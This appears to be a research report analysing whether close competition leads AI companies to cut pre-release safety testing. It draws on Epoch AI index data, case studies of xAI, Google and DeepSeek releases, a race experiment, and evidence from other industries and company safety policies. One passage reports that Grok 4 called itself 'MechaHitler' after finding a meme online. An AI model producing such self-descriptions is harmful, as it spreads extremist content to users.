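Reverse causality can occur if a trailing company closes the gap by cutting its tests. Less testing could speed up the company's actual progress, or it could only make the company look closer by getting its models released sooner, since capability indexes ignore unreleased models.

### How much a company gains by testing less

How much a company gains by testing less depends on whether it has to finish the tests before starting its next model. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model that scores 5 ECI points higher than its last one, tests it for another 90 days, and only then starts on the next. It improves by about 10 points a year. A rival that works the same way but tests for 15 days improves by about 17 points a year, enough to close a 12-point gap in 20 months.

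If both companies build the next model while they test the last one, they each gain about 20 points a year however long they test. If the rival cuts 75 days of testing, it releases each model 75 days earlier but gains no further ground after that. Large AI companies can probably do much of this work in parallel, so the one-off gain seems more realistic. Still, an earlier release brings in revenue and user feedback sooner, which can help with the next model.

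Skipping automated tests saves little computing power. The 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI reported for red teaming GPT-5.6 would take a cluster of 200,000 of the same chips three and a half hours. Saving skilled staff time may matter more, if the people who would have run the tests can work on training instead.

### How longer testing makes a company look behind

Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day, it took the best model of each kind available by then. This method excludes finished models that are still in testing.

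Suppose two companies are equally good and both improve by 15 ECI points a year, roughly the pace of the best models since 2024. One tests each model for 90 days and the other for 15. The careful company's newest public model is always 90 days old, which puts it 3.7 points below what the company has in-house. The other company's is only 0.6 points below. The careful company therefore appears about 3.1 points behind:

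(90 − 15) / 365 × 15 ≈ 3.1

That is more than o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 3.1-point gap is an average, because companies release models at intervals. If both companies finish a new model on the same day every 60 days, the careful one appears 2.5 points behind for 45 of those days and 4.9 points behind for the other 15. A researcher who measured the gap on a single date could get either number.

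If the leader and the follower both cut their testing from 90 days to 15, their scores rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. An equal cut across the industry therefore can't explain why the gap closed. For reduced testing to explain it, followers would have to cut their testing by more than leaders did.

Something similar happened with o3. Epoch AI's table lists it as published on 20 December 2024 but released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. In the meantime, OpenAI's best score on the index was o1's 142.8. Google took the lead on 25 March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 145.1, and held it until o3 came out 22 days later at 147.3. (These scores come from a slightly different fit of the index than the 146.8 given earlier for o3.) The version of o3 that OpenAI had in December may have been weaker than the one it released, so it's unclear whether Google was ever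 ahead of OpenAI's best unreleased model.

Most of that wait probably wasn't spent on outside testing, since METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned only 15 days. The index can't distinguish a company that waits in order to test from one that waits because it is short of chips. A company that withholds a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can also look further behind than it is.

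Researchers could reduce the problem by dating each model to the start of its testing window instead of its release. In the invented example, this would bring the gap back to zero. However, companies have published when testing started for only a few models.

### When both directions operate

Two equations show what happens if closeness affects caution and caution also affects closeness. Let *C* be a company's caution and *P* its closeness to its rivals:

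*C* = *a* − *bP* + *u*

*P* = *d* − *eC* + *v*

Here *b* is how much closeness reduces caution, which is what a study of the race effect is meant to estimate, and *e* is how much caution reduces closeness. The constants *a* and *d* set the starting levels. Everything else that affects caution, such as a new head of safety, goes into *u*, and everything else that affects closeness, such as a delivery of chips, goes into *v*. We assume that *u* and *v* are independent, and that *be* is less than 1 so that the two effects don't amplify each other without limit.

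Substituting each equation into the other gives:

*C* = (*a* − *bd* + *u* − *bv*) / (1 − *be*)

*P* = (*d* − *ea* + *v* − *eu*) / (1 − *be*)

The trouble is that *u* now appears in the formula for closeness. If a new head of safety lengthens the tests, caution rises and closeness falls, and a regression of caution on closeness attributes this to competition. The slope of that regression is the covariance of *C* and *P* divided by the variance of *P*, which works out as:

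slope = −(*b*·var(*v*) + *e*·var(*u*)) / (var(*v*) + *e*²·var(*u*))

A correct estimate would be −*b*. The table shows the slope with *e* = 0.5.

| True effect of closeness (−*b*) | Variance of *v* relative to *u* | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | −0.40 |
| −0.3 | Equal | −0.64 |
| 0 | Four times as large | −0.12 |
| −0.3 | Four times as large | −0.40 |

When the variances are equal, the regression gives a slope of −0.4 even if closeness has no effect. If the true effect is −0.3 and the variances are still equal, the regression more than doubles it. But a slope of −0.4 can also come from a true effect of −0.3 if *v* varies more. A researcher who sees only the slope can't tell these cases apart, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

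Subtracting the true effect from the slope leaves the bias:

bias = −*e*(1 − *be*)·var(*u*) / (var(*v*) + *e*²·var(*u*))

The bias shrinks as var(*v*) grows, because more of the variation in closeness then comes from events unrelated to the company's own caution. An instrument isolates this kind of variation.

The measurement effect alone could produce a sizeable slope. At 15 points a year, each extra day of testing makes a follower look about 0.04 points further behind, so *e* is 0.04. If *u* has a standard deviation of 40 days of testing and *v* has one of 3 points, the regression would make each point of closeness appear to reduce testing by 5.6 days, even if no company reacts to its rivals.

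### Why leaders and followers differ

The direction of this bias depends on which company cuts testing. Suppose a follower is 5 points behind, both companies improve by 15 points a year, and the follower cuts testing to release 75 days earlier. The gap then appears to shrink to 1.9 points. If the leader makes the same cut instead, the gap appears to grow to 8.1 points.

For a leader, *e* is negative because more testing lets the others catch up. With *e* = −0.5, *b* = 0.3 and equal variances, the regression slope is +0.16. Close competition would seem to make the leader slightly more careful, even though it actually makes the leader less careful.

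Researchers can use this difference by estimating the slope separately for leaders and followers. If competition affects both equally, the true effect lies between the two slopes, which in this example are −0.64 and +0.16. A single regression on all the companies mixes two opposite biases, so its result depends on how many leaders and followers are in the data. The method works badly near a tie, because a follower that is 1 point behind and cuts 75 days of testing moves 2.1 points ahead, which widens the gap.

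Timing can also help distinguish the two explanations. If competition reduces caution, the gap should narrow before a company cuts testing on its next release, whereas the cut should come first if it is what closes the gap. But managers often expect a rival's launch, so competition may lead them to cut testing before the rival catches up on any index. The order of events is therefore better evidence when the rival's release was a surprise.

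Reverse causality is a poor explanation for OpenAI's cut in testing, because OpenAI was ahead when it released both GPT-4 and o3. Shorter tests would have widened its lead, yet the lead fell from about 11 points to less than 3. OpenAI did trail Google on the index in the three weeks before o3 came out, but race models predict that a trailing company will hurry a launch to regain first place. For reverse causality to explain the narrowing gap, OpenAI's rivals would have had to catch up by testing less.

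### Three companies that caught up

The table compares each company's best model, just before and just after a major release, with a leading OpenAI model of the time, using Epoch AI's scores. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the new model.

| Release | Compared with | Before | After | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | o3 | 6.1 points behind | 0.2 ahead | 5 × 10²⁶ |
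| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | o1 | 6.4 points behind | 2.2 ahead | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1 | 9.7 points behind | 3.0 behind | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI's range for Grok 4's score is 144 to 154, and it calls its compute estimate for the model speculative.

### xAI's missing report

xAI is the most plausible example of a company that caught up by being less careful. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless". According to Futurism, he also wrote that Google and OpenAI at least assess safety before deployment and document what they find, whereas xAI doesn't. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he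 gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It covers the versions that customers were already using, so it doesn't settle which tests xAI had run before release. The results were important, because Grok 4 scored at least 60 percent on a virology test on which human experts score 22 percent. If xAI had these results in July, it only failed to publish them. If it didn't, it released the model without knowing how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Only in the latter case could xAI have saved testing time.

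Soon after launch, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions in response. The fault suggests that the testing was thin, although testers can miss an odd question even when they have a long time to test.

The timing doesn't support the idea that a cut in caution closed the gap. Nolan reports that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests either, so there was no visible cut between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If testing delays the next model, a company that has always tested little could still gain ground steadily, but xAI closed the gap in one large step.

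xAI's later releases don't show a clear link between its position and its disclosure either. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company evaluated that model's safety-relevant behaviours before release. But Grok 4.5 again launched without a card on 9 July 2026, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from the company formed when SpaceX bought xAI, came five days later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat Grok 4.5 on six of the eight coding tests in the card that include both models, so the late card didn't go with first place this time.

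Computing power is a better explanation for Grok 4. xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips around the start of September 2024, ten months before the release, and Fortune (2024) described it as larger than any other single AI cluster. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says the cluster had grown to 200,000 chips and that the company used over ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power as GPT-5, though its figures for both models are speculative. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected xAI's next data centre to put the company ahead of most rivals in computing power again.

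xAI credits its engineers too, saying that they made training six times as efficient. Outsiders can't check this figure, but if it is roughly right, talent contributed a good deal as well.

Less testing could have helped xAI catch up, but it probably wasn't the whole explanation. If xAI had tested Grok 4 for another 90 days, it would have released the model on 7 October, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and Grok 4 would have been about 3 points behind the best model instead of level with o3. Ninety days is a generous assumption, because rivals were no longer giving outsiders nearly that long. Another 15 days, the length of METR's work on o3, would have set xAI back only about 0.6 points. By 2025, there may have been too little testing left for a follower to gain much by skipping it.

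### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a system card). A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, the day OpenAI released o3. A fuller report followed in late June.

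Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its safety pledges. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Google didn't say in its reply when those checks took place. The public evidence therefore shows that the report was late, but not that testing was shortened.

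Waiting for the card would have delayed the launch by 22 days, or about 0.9 points of progress at 15 points a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 9 points above Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the late card can explain only about a tenth of the improvement. Waiting would have affected the ranking more, because Google's model would have come out on the same day as o3 and would never have led the index.

The model that closed the gap had also already been trained when it launched without a card, so leaving out the card can't have freed up time to train it. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, saw the late and thin card as part of a "race to the bottom", according to Fortune. In his view, competition reduced transparency, as race models predict. The dates fit this reading better than reverse causality, but they don't show why Google launched before the card was ready.

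It is less clear what did close the gap. Epoch AI classes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model and found a jump in performance when companies adopted reasoning methods. But Google's earlier and smaller reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only half a point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google may also have used more computing power, but the amount isn't public.

Meta's example shows that thin documentation doesn't guarantee that a company will catch up. Nolan describes the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, as about as brief as Google's. The stronger of the two Llama 4 models in Epoch AI's table scored 133.1, 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

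### DeepSeek's fast catch-up

The Chinese company DeepSeek used far less computing power than xAI to catch up. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other and scored about the same, at 139.9 and 139.2, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 100 times as much computing power for Grok 3. Computing power may therefore explain how xAI caught up, but not how DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek released R1 25 days after its previous model, V3, and gained 6.7 points with about 6 percent more training compute. Lighter testing can't explain a jump that large. At 15 points a year, 6.7 points is more than five months of progress, so DeepSeek would have had to skip more than five months of testing on R1 alone.

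A new training method is a much better explanation. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about four months before R1. Once a leader has shown that an approach works, a follower can concentrate on it and avoid many dead ends. This kind of copying requires talented engineers but no access to the leader's model.

A follower can also copy more directly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek used R1's outputs this way to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. A follower that distils a rival's public model can catch up faster without cutting any of its own tests. The scores and compute estimates can't show whether R1 benefited from distilling a rival's model, or how much of its progress came from DeepSeek's own research.

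If followers copy released models, a leader that cuts testing to release sooner could eventually help its rivals catch up, because they can study its model sooner. The gap would widen at first and then narrow, so a study that measured it only months later might mistake the leader for a follower.

DeepSeek's later models are further evidence that less testing doesn't give a company a lasting advantage. The company was 3.0 points behind the best model when it released R1, 5.1 points behind when it updated R1 in May 2025, and 7.0 points behind when it released V3.2 that December. If less testing had made DeepSeek improve faster than its rivals, the gap should have kept shrinking unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, held the company back.

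Open-weight models as a group also fell slightly further behind. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once its score is statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model's. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag is six months.

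## Evidence from experiments and other industries

The few AI companies have made too few releases to show whether close competition reduces caution or reduced caution makes competition closer. Researchers can instead run controlled experiments in which people race each other, or study industries with far more decisions to compare. The results are useful for AI only to the extent that the situations studied resemble an AI release.

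### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants, who each ran a company in a technological race. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's last move, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

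An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did, but it raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and their chance of one was the share of their moves that were Unsafe multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Suppose the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe every round ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes one Unsafe move wins by half a step and has a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. A player who always plays Unsafe has an expected 12 points. The best reply is therefore to be slightly less safe than the rival, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the rival can do the same.

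Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

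The 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, more often than the other two groups, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But the researchers added and recruited this group after seeing the first results. It was 69 percent South African, while the 60 percent group was 23 percent South African. Once the analysis adjusted for players' backgrounds and risk preferences, the difference was no longer significant.

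### What predicted an Unsafe move

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so its low p-values are weaker evidence than they would be if the patterns had been predicted in advance.

A rival's Unsafe move was the best predictor of a player's own. In the fullest model, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means the odds of playing Unsafe are about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe would then have a 65 percent chance. In the type of model the researchers preregistered, though, the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, so the larger figure may partly reflect differences between pairs and not players' reactions to the latest move.

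The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being further ahead reduced Unsafe play significantly in the full model that included the player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the one that left it out (p = 0.113). Both results apply only when the two players had just played Safe. Combining the coefficients of the model with the first move gives the effect of position in the other situations:

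| Moves in the previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe, per extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | × 0.74 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Only the player Unsafe | × 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | × 1.23 |

Players who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. The combined figures are imprecise, but the difference between the first and third rows is significant (p = 0.011). Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so only a minority of rounds followed two Safe moves. In simpler models that estimate one effect for all situations, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly at the 5 percent level.

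### Why the experiment doesn't settle the question

All players started level, so a player's lead was always half a step for each Unsafe move they had made beyond the rival's total. Position therefore depended only on the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Suppose one player chooses Unsafe 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and both ignore position. After four rounds, the riskier player will on average be one step ahead and will still be playing Unsafe more often. Someone running a regression would wrongly conclude that being ahead makes people reckless. This is a small version of the two-way causation between caution and closeness, and here it works against the paper's claim. If falling behind does make players take risks, the regression would understate the effect because riskier players tend to get ahead. The first move is a rough measure of a player's temperament, which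 may be why the estimate got stronger when the model included it.

The experiment also didn't vary competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. Nobody played alone or against a distant rival, so there was no comparison for a close race. The regressions measure who is ahead, not how close the players are, so players three steps ahead and three steps behind are at opposite ends of the scale even though their races are equally lopsided.

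The setback rule is another problem because it exempts losers. A player with no chance of catching up gains 1.4 points from each Unsafe move and risks nothing. Some players who were behind may therefore have played Unsafe as a sensible response to this rule, rather than out of fear of falling behind. In most models of an AI race, by contrast, a disaster harms everyone, including the company that lost.

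Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. The four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The model roughly reproduces how often each group played Unsafe. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data, and none responds to whether a player is ahead or behind. The model therefore supports the idea that players copy each other, but it can't test whether falling behind matters.

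### Assigning the starting gap at random

A new version of the experiment could fix the main flaw by randomly assigning each pair a starting gap of 0, 2 or 4 steps and randomly choosing who leads. The starting gap would then be unrelated to players' temperaments, so a difference in first-round choices between the groups would be an effect of the gap. Researchers could also compare later rounds, as long as they grouped players by their assigned gap rather than their current one, which depends on earlier moves.

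These distances would affect whether a follower has time to overtake. A follower gains at most half a step per round. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a follower 2 steps behind needs five Unsafe moves to overtake, and every race lasts long enough for that. A follower 4 steps behind needs nine, and only 41 percent of races last that long.

The setback should also hit both players, as a disaster does in the theoretical models. The experiment could then test whether players who are level take the most risks, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or can both hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's.

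Such an experiment would have to be larger than the original, whose analysis included 338 players. It would need about 360 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in first-round Unsafe choices from 58 to 68 percent. With separate groups for level players and for leaders and followers at each distance, the total would be about 1,800 players. Paying them at the original rates would cost at most £12,600 before platform fees.

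Randomly assigning the starting gap between rivals in an experiment would show how people respond to a close rival when £2 is at stake, but not how a company responds when it has billions of dollars, a safety team and a reputation to consider. Decisions by professionals whose careers or sales are at stake are a better guide to that.

### Rushed research in structural biology

The closest parallel to testing before release comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition in *Race to the Bottom* using the Protein Data Bank, a public database that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of their sample. The database calculates or checks several measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, so scientists can't exaggerate the quality of their work. AI releases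 have no comparable check, and companies write their own safety reports.

Their theoretical model describes a scientist who has started a project and must decide how long to work on it. If she spends time *m*, the project is worth

*e*^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂]

to her. *P* is the project's potential, meaning how important the protein is, and *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but ever more slowly. The first term reduces the value of results that come later. The bracket is her expected share of the credit: she finishes first with probability *π* and gets *θ*₁, or second and gets the smaller share *θ*₂. An extra month of work raises *Q* but lowers *π*. If a rival is more likely to be working on the same protein, or likely to have started at about the same time, waiting becomes riskier and she publishes sooner.

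In this model, competition makes scientists rush even though they can't see their rivals' progress. By contrast, closeness has no effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model when teams can't see each other's capabilities. How close companies expect the race to be may therefore matter, as well as any gap on a public index.

The model predicts that important proteins attract more rivals and therefore end up with worse structures. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from facts that scientists knew before they started, such as its type and how many papers others had already written about it. They then compared proteins near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th):

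| Outcome | High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race | 4 percentage points (60 percent) higher |
| Time to complete | Over two months shorter |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Actual races can't explain a quality gap this large. If quality fell only in the extra 4 percent of projects that faced a race, it would have to fall by more than 17 standard deviations in those projects to lower the average by 0.7 standard deviations. If competition is the cause, it must work mainly through the fear that a rival might exist. For AI companies, that would make managers' beliefs about their rivals at least as important as benchmark scores.

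The main threat to the study is that important proteins may also be harder to solve, which would lower the quality of their structures even without rivals. Hill and Stein found that controlling for protein complexity barely changed their estimates. They also used structural genomics researchers as a comparison group, because these researchers receive federal funding to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures.

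If important proteins are just harder to study, quality should fall as steeply with potential among structural genomics researchers as among ordinary scientists, who race to publish. Suppose it fell by 0.2 standard deviations among the structural genomics researchers and by 0.6 among the ordinary scientists. Difficulty could explain the shared 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 would be the estimated effect of competition. Hill and Stein found a steeper fall among the ordinary scientists. This doesn't rule out every alternative, since the two groups may also differ in their methods or in how they handle difficult proteins.

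The study's third check was a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed a project faced. Those who believed competition was intense said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The AI race experiment lacks this kind of random assignment, but survey answers may differ from what people do in the laboratory.

Scientists rushed even though coming second isn't a disaster in their field. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. An AI company that launches second also keeps selling its model, so the race for customers could affect testing even if it isn't winner-take-all.

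Of the three outside studies, this one gives the best reason to expect AI companies to test less when rivals are close. In both settings, the people who benefit from finishing early also decide when the work is good enough, and outsiders can't easily see what they skipped. But a scientist publishes a given structure once, while an AI company releases new versions every couple of months and may lose customers over a bad one. Regulators or the press can also punish a company for an accident.

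The effects of rushing can also be harder to reverse in AI. Later teams restored most of the lost quality in the protein database, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI company can likewise improve its next model, but that doesn't undo harm the earlier one caused, and the company can't take back a model whose weights it has published.

### Drug reviews against a deadline

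Race models are based on two assumptions, that rivalry brings a launch forward and that the lost time makes the product less safe. Evidence on drug approvals is relevant only to the second. Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for deciding on new drugs. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems once on the market than drugs approved at other times.

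The drugs the FDA approves just before its deadline may cause more problems because they are more difficult to assess. Suppose the FDA reviews 60 simple drugs, 2 percent of which later cause problems, and 40 difficult ones, 10 percent of which do. It approves 50 simple and 10 difficult drugs early, and the rest just before the deadline. About 3 percent of the early approvals and 8 percent of the late ones will cause problems, even if the deadline made no reviewer less careful. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so comparisons of this kind depend on a small number of drugs. A stronger test would compare similar drugs before and after a change in the length of the deadline.

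A fixed launch date can put AI testers in much the same position as drug reviewers, as reportedly happened with GPT-4o. But the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews, and others set its deadlines. An AI company chooses its own launch date and can drop it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The drug study makes it more plausible that hurried checks miss dangers, but it is not evidence that rivals cause the hurry.

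Carpenter and colleagues measured problems after approval, not days of review, so a faster review that caught just as many dangers would not count as less careful. A study of AI models that used a similar measure would avoid much of the dispute over whether automated tests have made up for shorter testing windows.

### When rivals speed up protection

Competition seems to make software companies fix security flaws sooner. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied how long vendors took to release these fixes, called patches, and separated two ways other vendors could affect that time.

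The "competition effect" arises because customers compare vendors of similar products and punish the slow ones. It brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The "disclosure threat" arises when the same flaw affects several vendors, whether or not they are rivals. The first vendor to patch implicitly reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts the other vendors' customers at risk. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Vendors with higher sales of the product also patched sooner, by about 2.5 days for every additional 10 percent in sales.

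*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010), a later version of the research, again found that both rivals and other affected vendors influence patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* separately found that vendors patch faster once a flaw is public, which is consistent with the threat of disclosure having an effect.

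The estimates rely on differences in how many vendors share a flaw, and these differences aren't random. A flaw that affects many products may be more serious, attract more attention or be easier to fix because vendors can learn from each other's patches. Any of these could speed up patching without competitive pressure. The result may also depend on the market. Among makers of free web browsers, patching was faster in more concentrated markets, although the benefit shrank when one vendor became too dominant.

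Even if the 52-day figure is right, it doesn't contradict the finding from structural biology. Releasing a patch quickly protects a vendor's customers, whereas testing an AI model for longer delays its release. Pressure to move fast therefore helps patching but harms testing. Customers can also see whether a patch has arrived, but not whether an AI company skipped a test.

The same vendor can be careless before release and quick to protect customers afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a theoretical model in which being able to patch later gives a vendor a reason to release a product early with more bugs. When a second firm enters the market, the firm whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with a buggier product, but invests more in patching. Fast patching therefore isn't evidence that a vendor was careful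 before release, and being able to patch may have made it less careful.

AI companies also fix problems after release, as xAI did with Grok 4 and Anthropic with Fable 5. If business customers compare how quickly companies do this, close competition could speed up fixes. One company's fix could also reveal a trick that works on other companies' models, which would push them to fix it too. But a software patch usually closes a specific hole, whereas retraining a model to remove one fault can leave related faults in place or create new ones. Some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are also too serious to leave until after release.

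A study of AI companies should therefore score testing and later fixes separately, so that faster fixes don't hide a cut in testing. Findings from other industries suggest that companies facing close rivals should cut most from slow checks that customers can't see, such as an open-ended search for new dangers, and least from tests for visible faults that would reduce sales. If they cut both equally, the race explanation would have to rest on something other than what customers notice.

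## What company policies and decisions say about motive

Evidence from other industries can make the race explanation more plausible, but only evidence from inside an AI company can show why it tested a particular model for a week instead of a month. Historians and political scientists study single cases like this through process tracing. They work out what they would expect to find if each explanation were true, such as emails, meeting notes or changed plans, and check whether it exists.

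The race explanation has two steps. A company hurries its launch because of a rival, and the hurry then shortens testing. A memo showing that a company moved a launch date because of a rival is evidence only for the first step, since the testers may already have finished.

| Explanation | Trace it should leave | Trace that hardly any other explanation would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | Managers discussed rivals' plans before setting the date | A message that moves the launch forward after a rival's announcement and cuts planned tests to fit |
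| Smaller releases | Staff classed the model as a minor update before planning its tests | A rule linking testing to the size of the update, which staff applied whatever rivals did |
| Better testing | The new test existed before the company dropped the old one | A decision to drop the old test because the new one caught the same problems |
| Regulation | Lawyers reviewed the launch before managers set the date | A launch date that moved when a legal deadline moved |
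| More dangerous models | Worrying results reached managers before a delay | A launch held back because of a specific test result |
| Less testing closed the gap | The cut in testing came before the gap narrowed | A plan that moved testers to the next model, which then came out sooner |

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that rivals caused a cut in testing. Suppose also that managers would have discussed rivals beforehand in 95 percent of cases where rivals were the cause, and in 50 percent of cases where they were not. Finding such a discussion then raises the probability only to 66 percent, while establishing that there was none lowers it to 9 percent. Checking for the discussion is called a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass it to remain plausible.

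A message in which a manager explicitly cuts tests because of a rival is smoking-gun evidence that competition was the cause. If managers write such messages in 20 percent of cases where rivals were the cause and 1 percent of cases where they weren't, finding one raises the probability that rivals were the cause from 50 to 95 percent, but finding none lowers it only to 45 percent. Both calculations assume that the researcher can search the whole record. Outsiders see only what companies publish and employees leak, so for them the absence of a message is much weaker evidence.

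### OpenAI's competitor clause

In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
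- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI have safeguards of its own. The AI critic Gary Marcus told them that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. He is an outsider, so his view adds no evidence about what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

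As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. Since it promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, this is some evidence that it hasn't formally done so. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the safeguards on them, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a careless rival could affect it without OpenAI announcing anything.

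The clause can't explain the short testing window for o3. It covers safeguards for models with High or Critical capabilities, not the length of tests, and OpenAI found no High risk in o3. OpenAI published the clause the day before o3's release, when testing was finished or nearly finished.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and said its stricter practices weren't solely a response to the Hugging Face breach, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. Rivals' progress was therefore part of OpenAI's case for more caution, and a document that mentions rivals isn't automatically evidence of less caution.

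### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026), which covers catastrophic risks, makes a commitment to delay depend on how far ahead the company is. The commitment applies if Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

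Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". If all competitors with comparable models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic also commits to match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. The policy contains no commitment to delay if a close competitor is careless.

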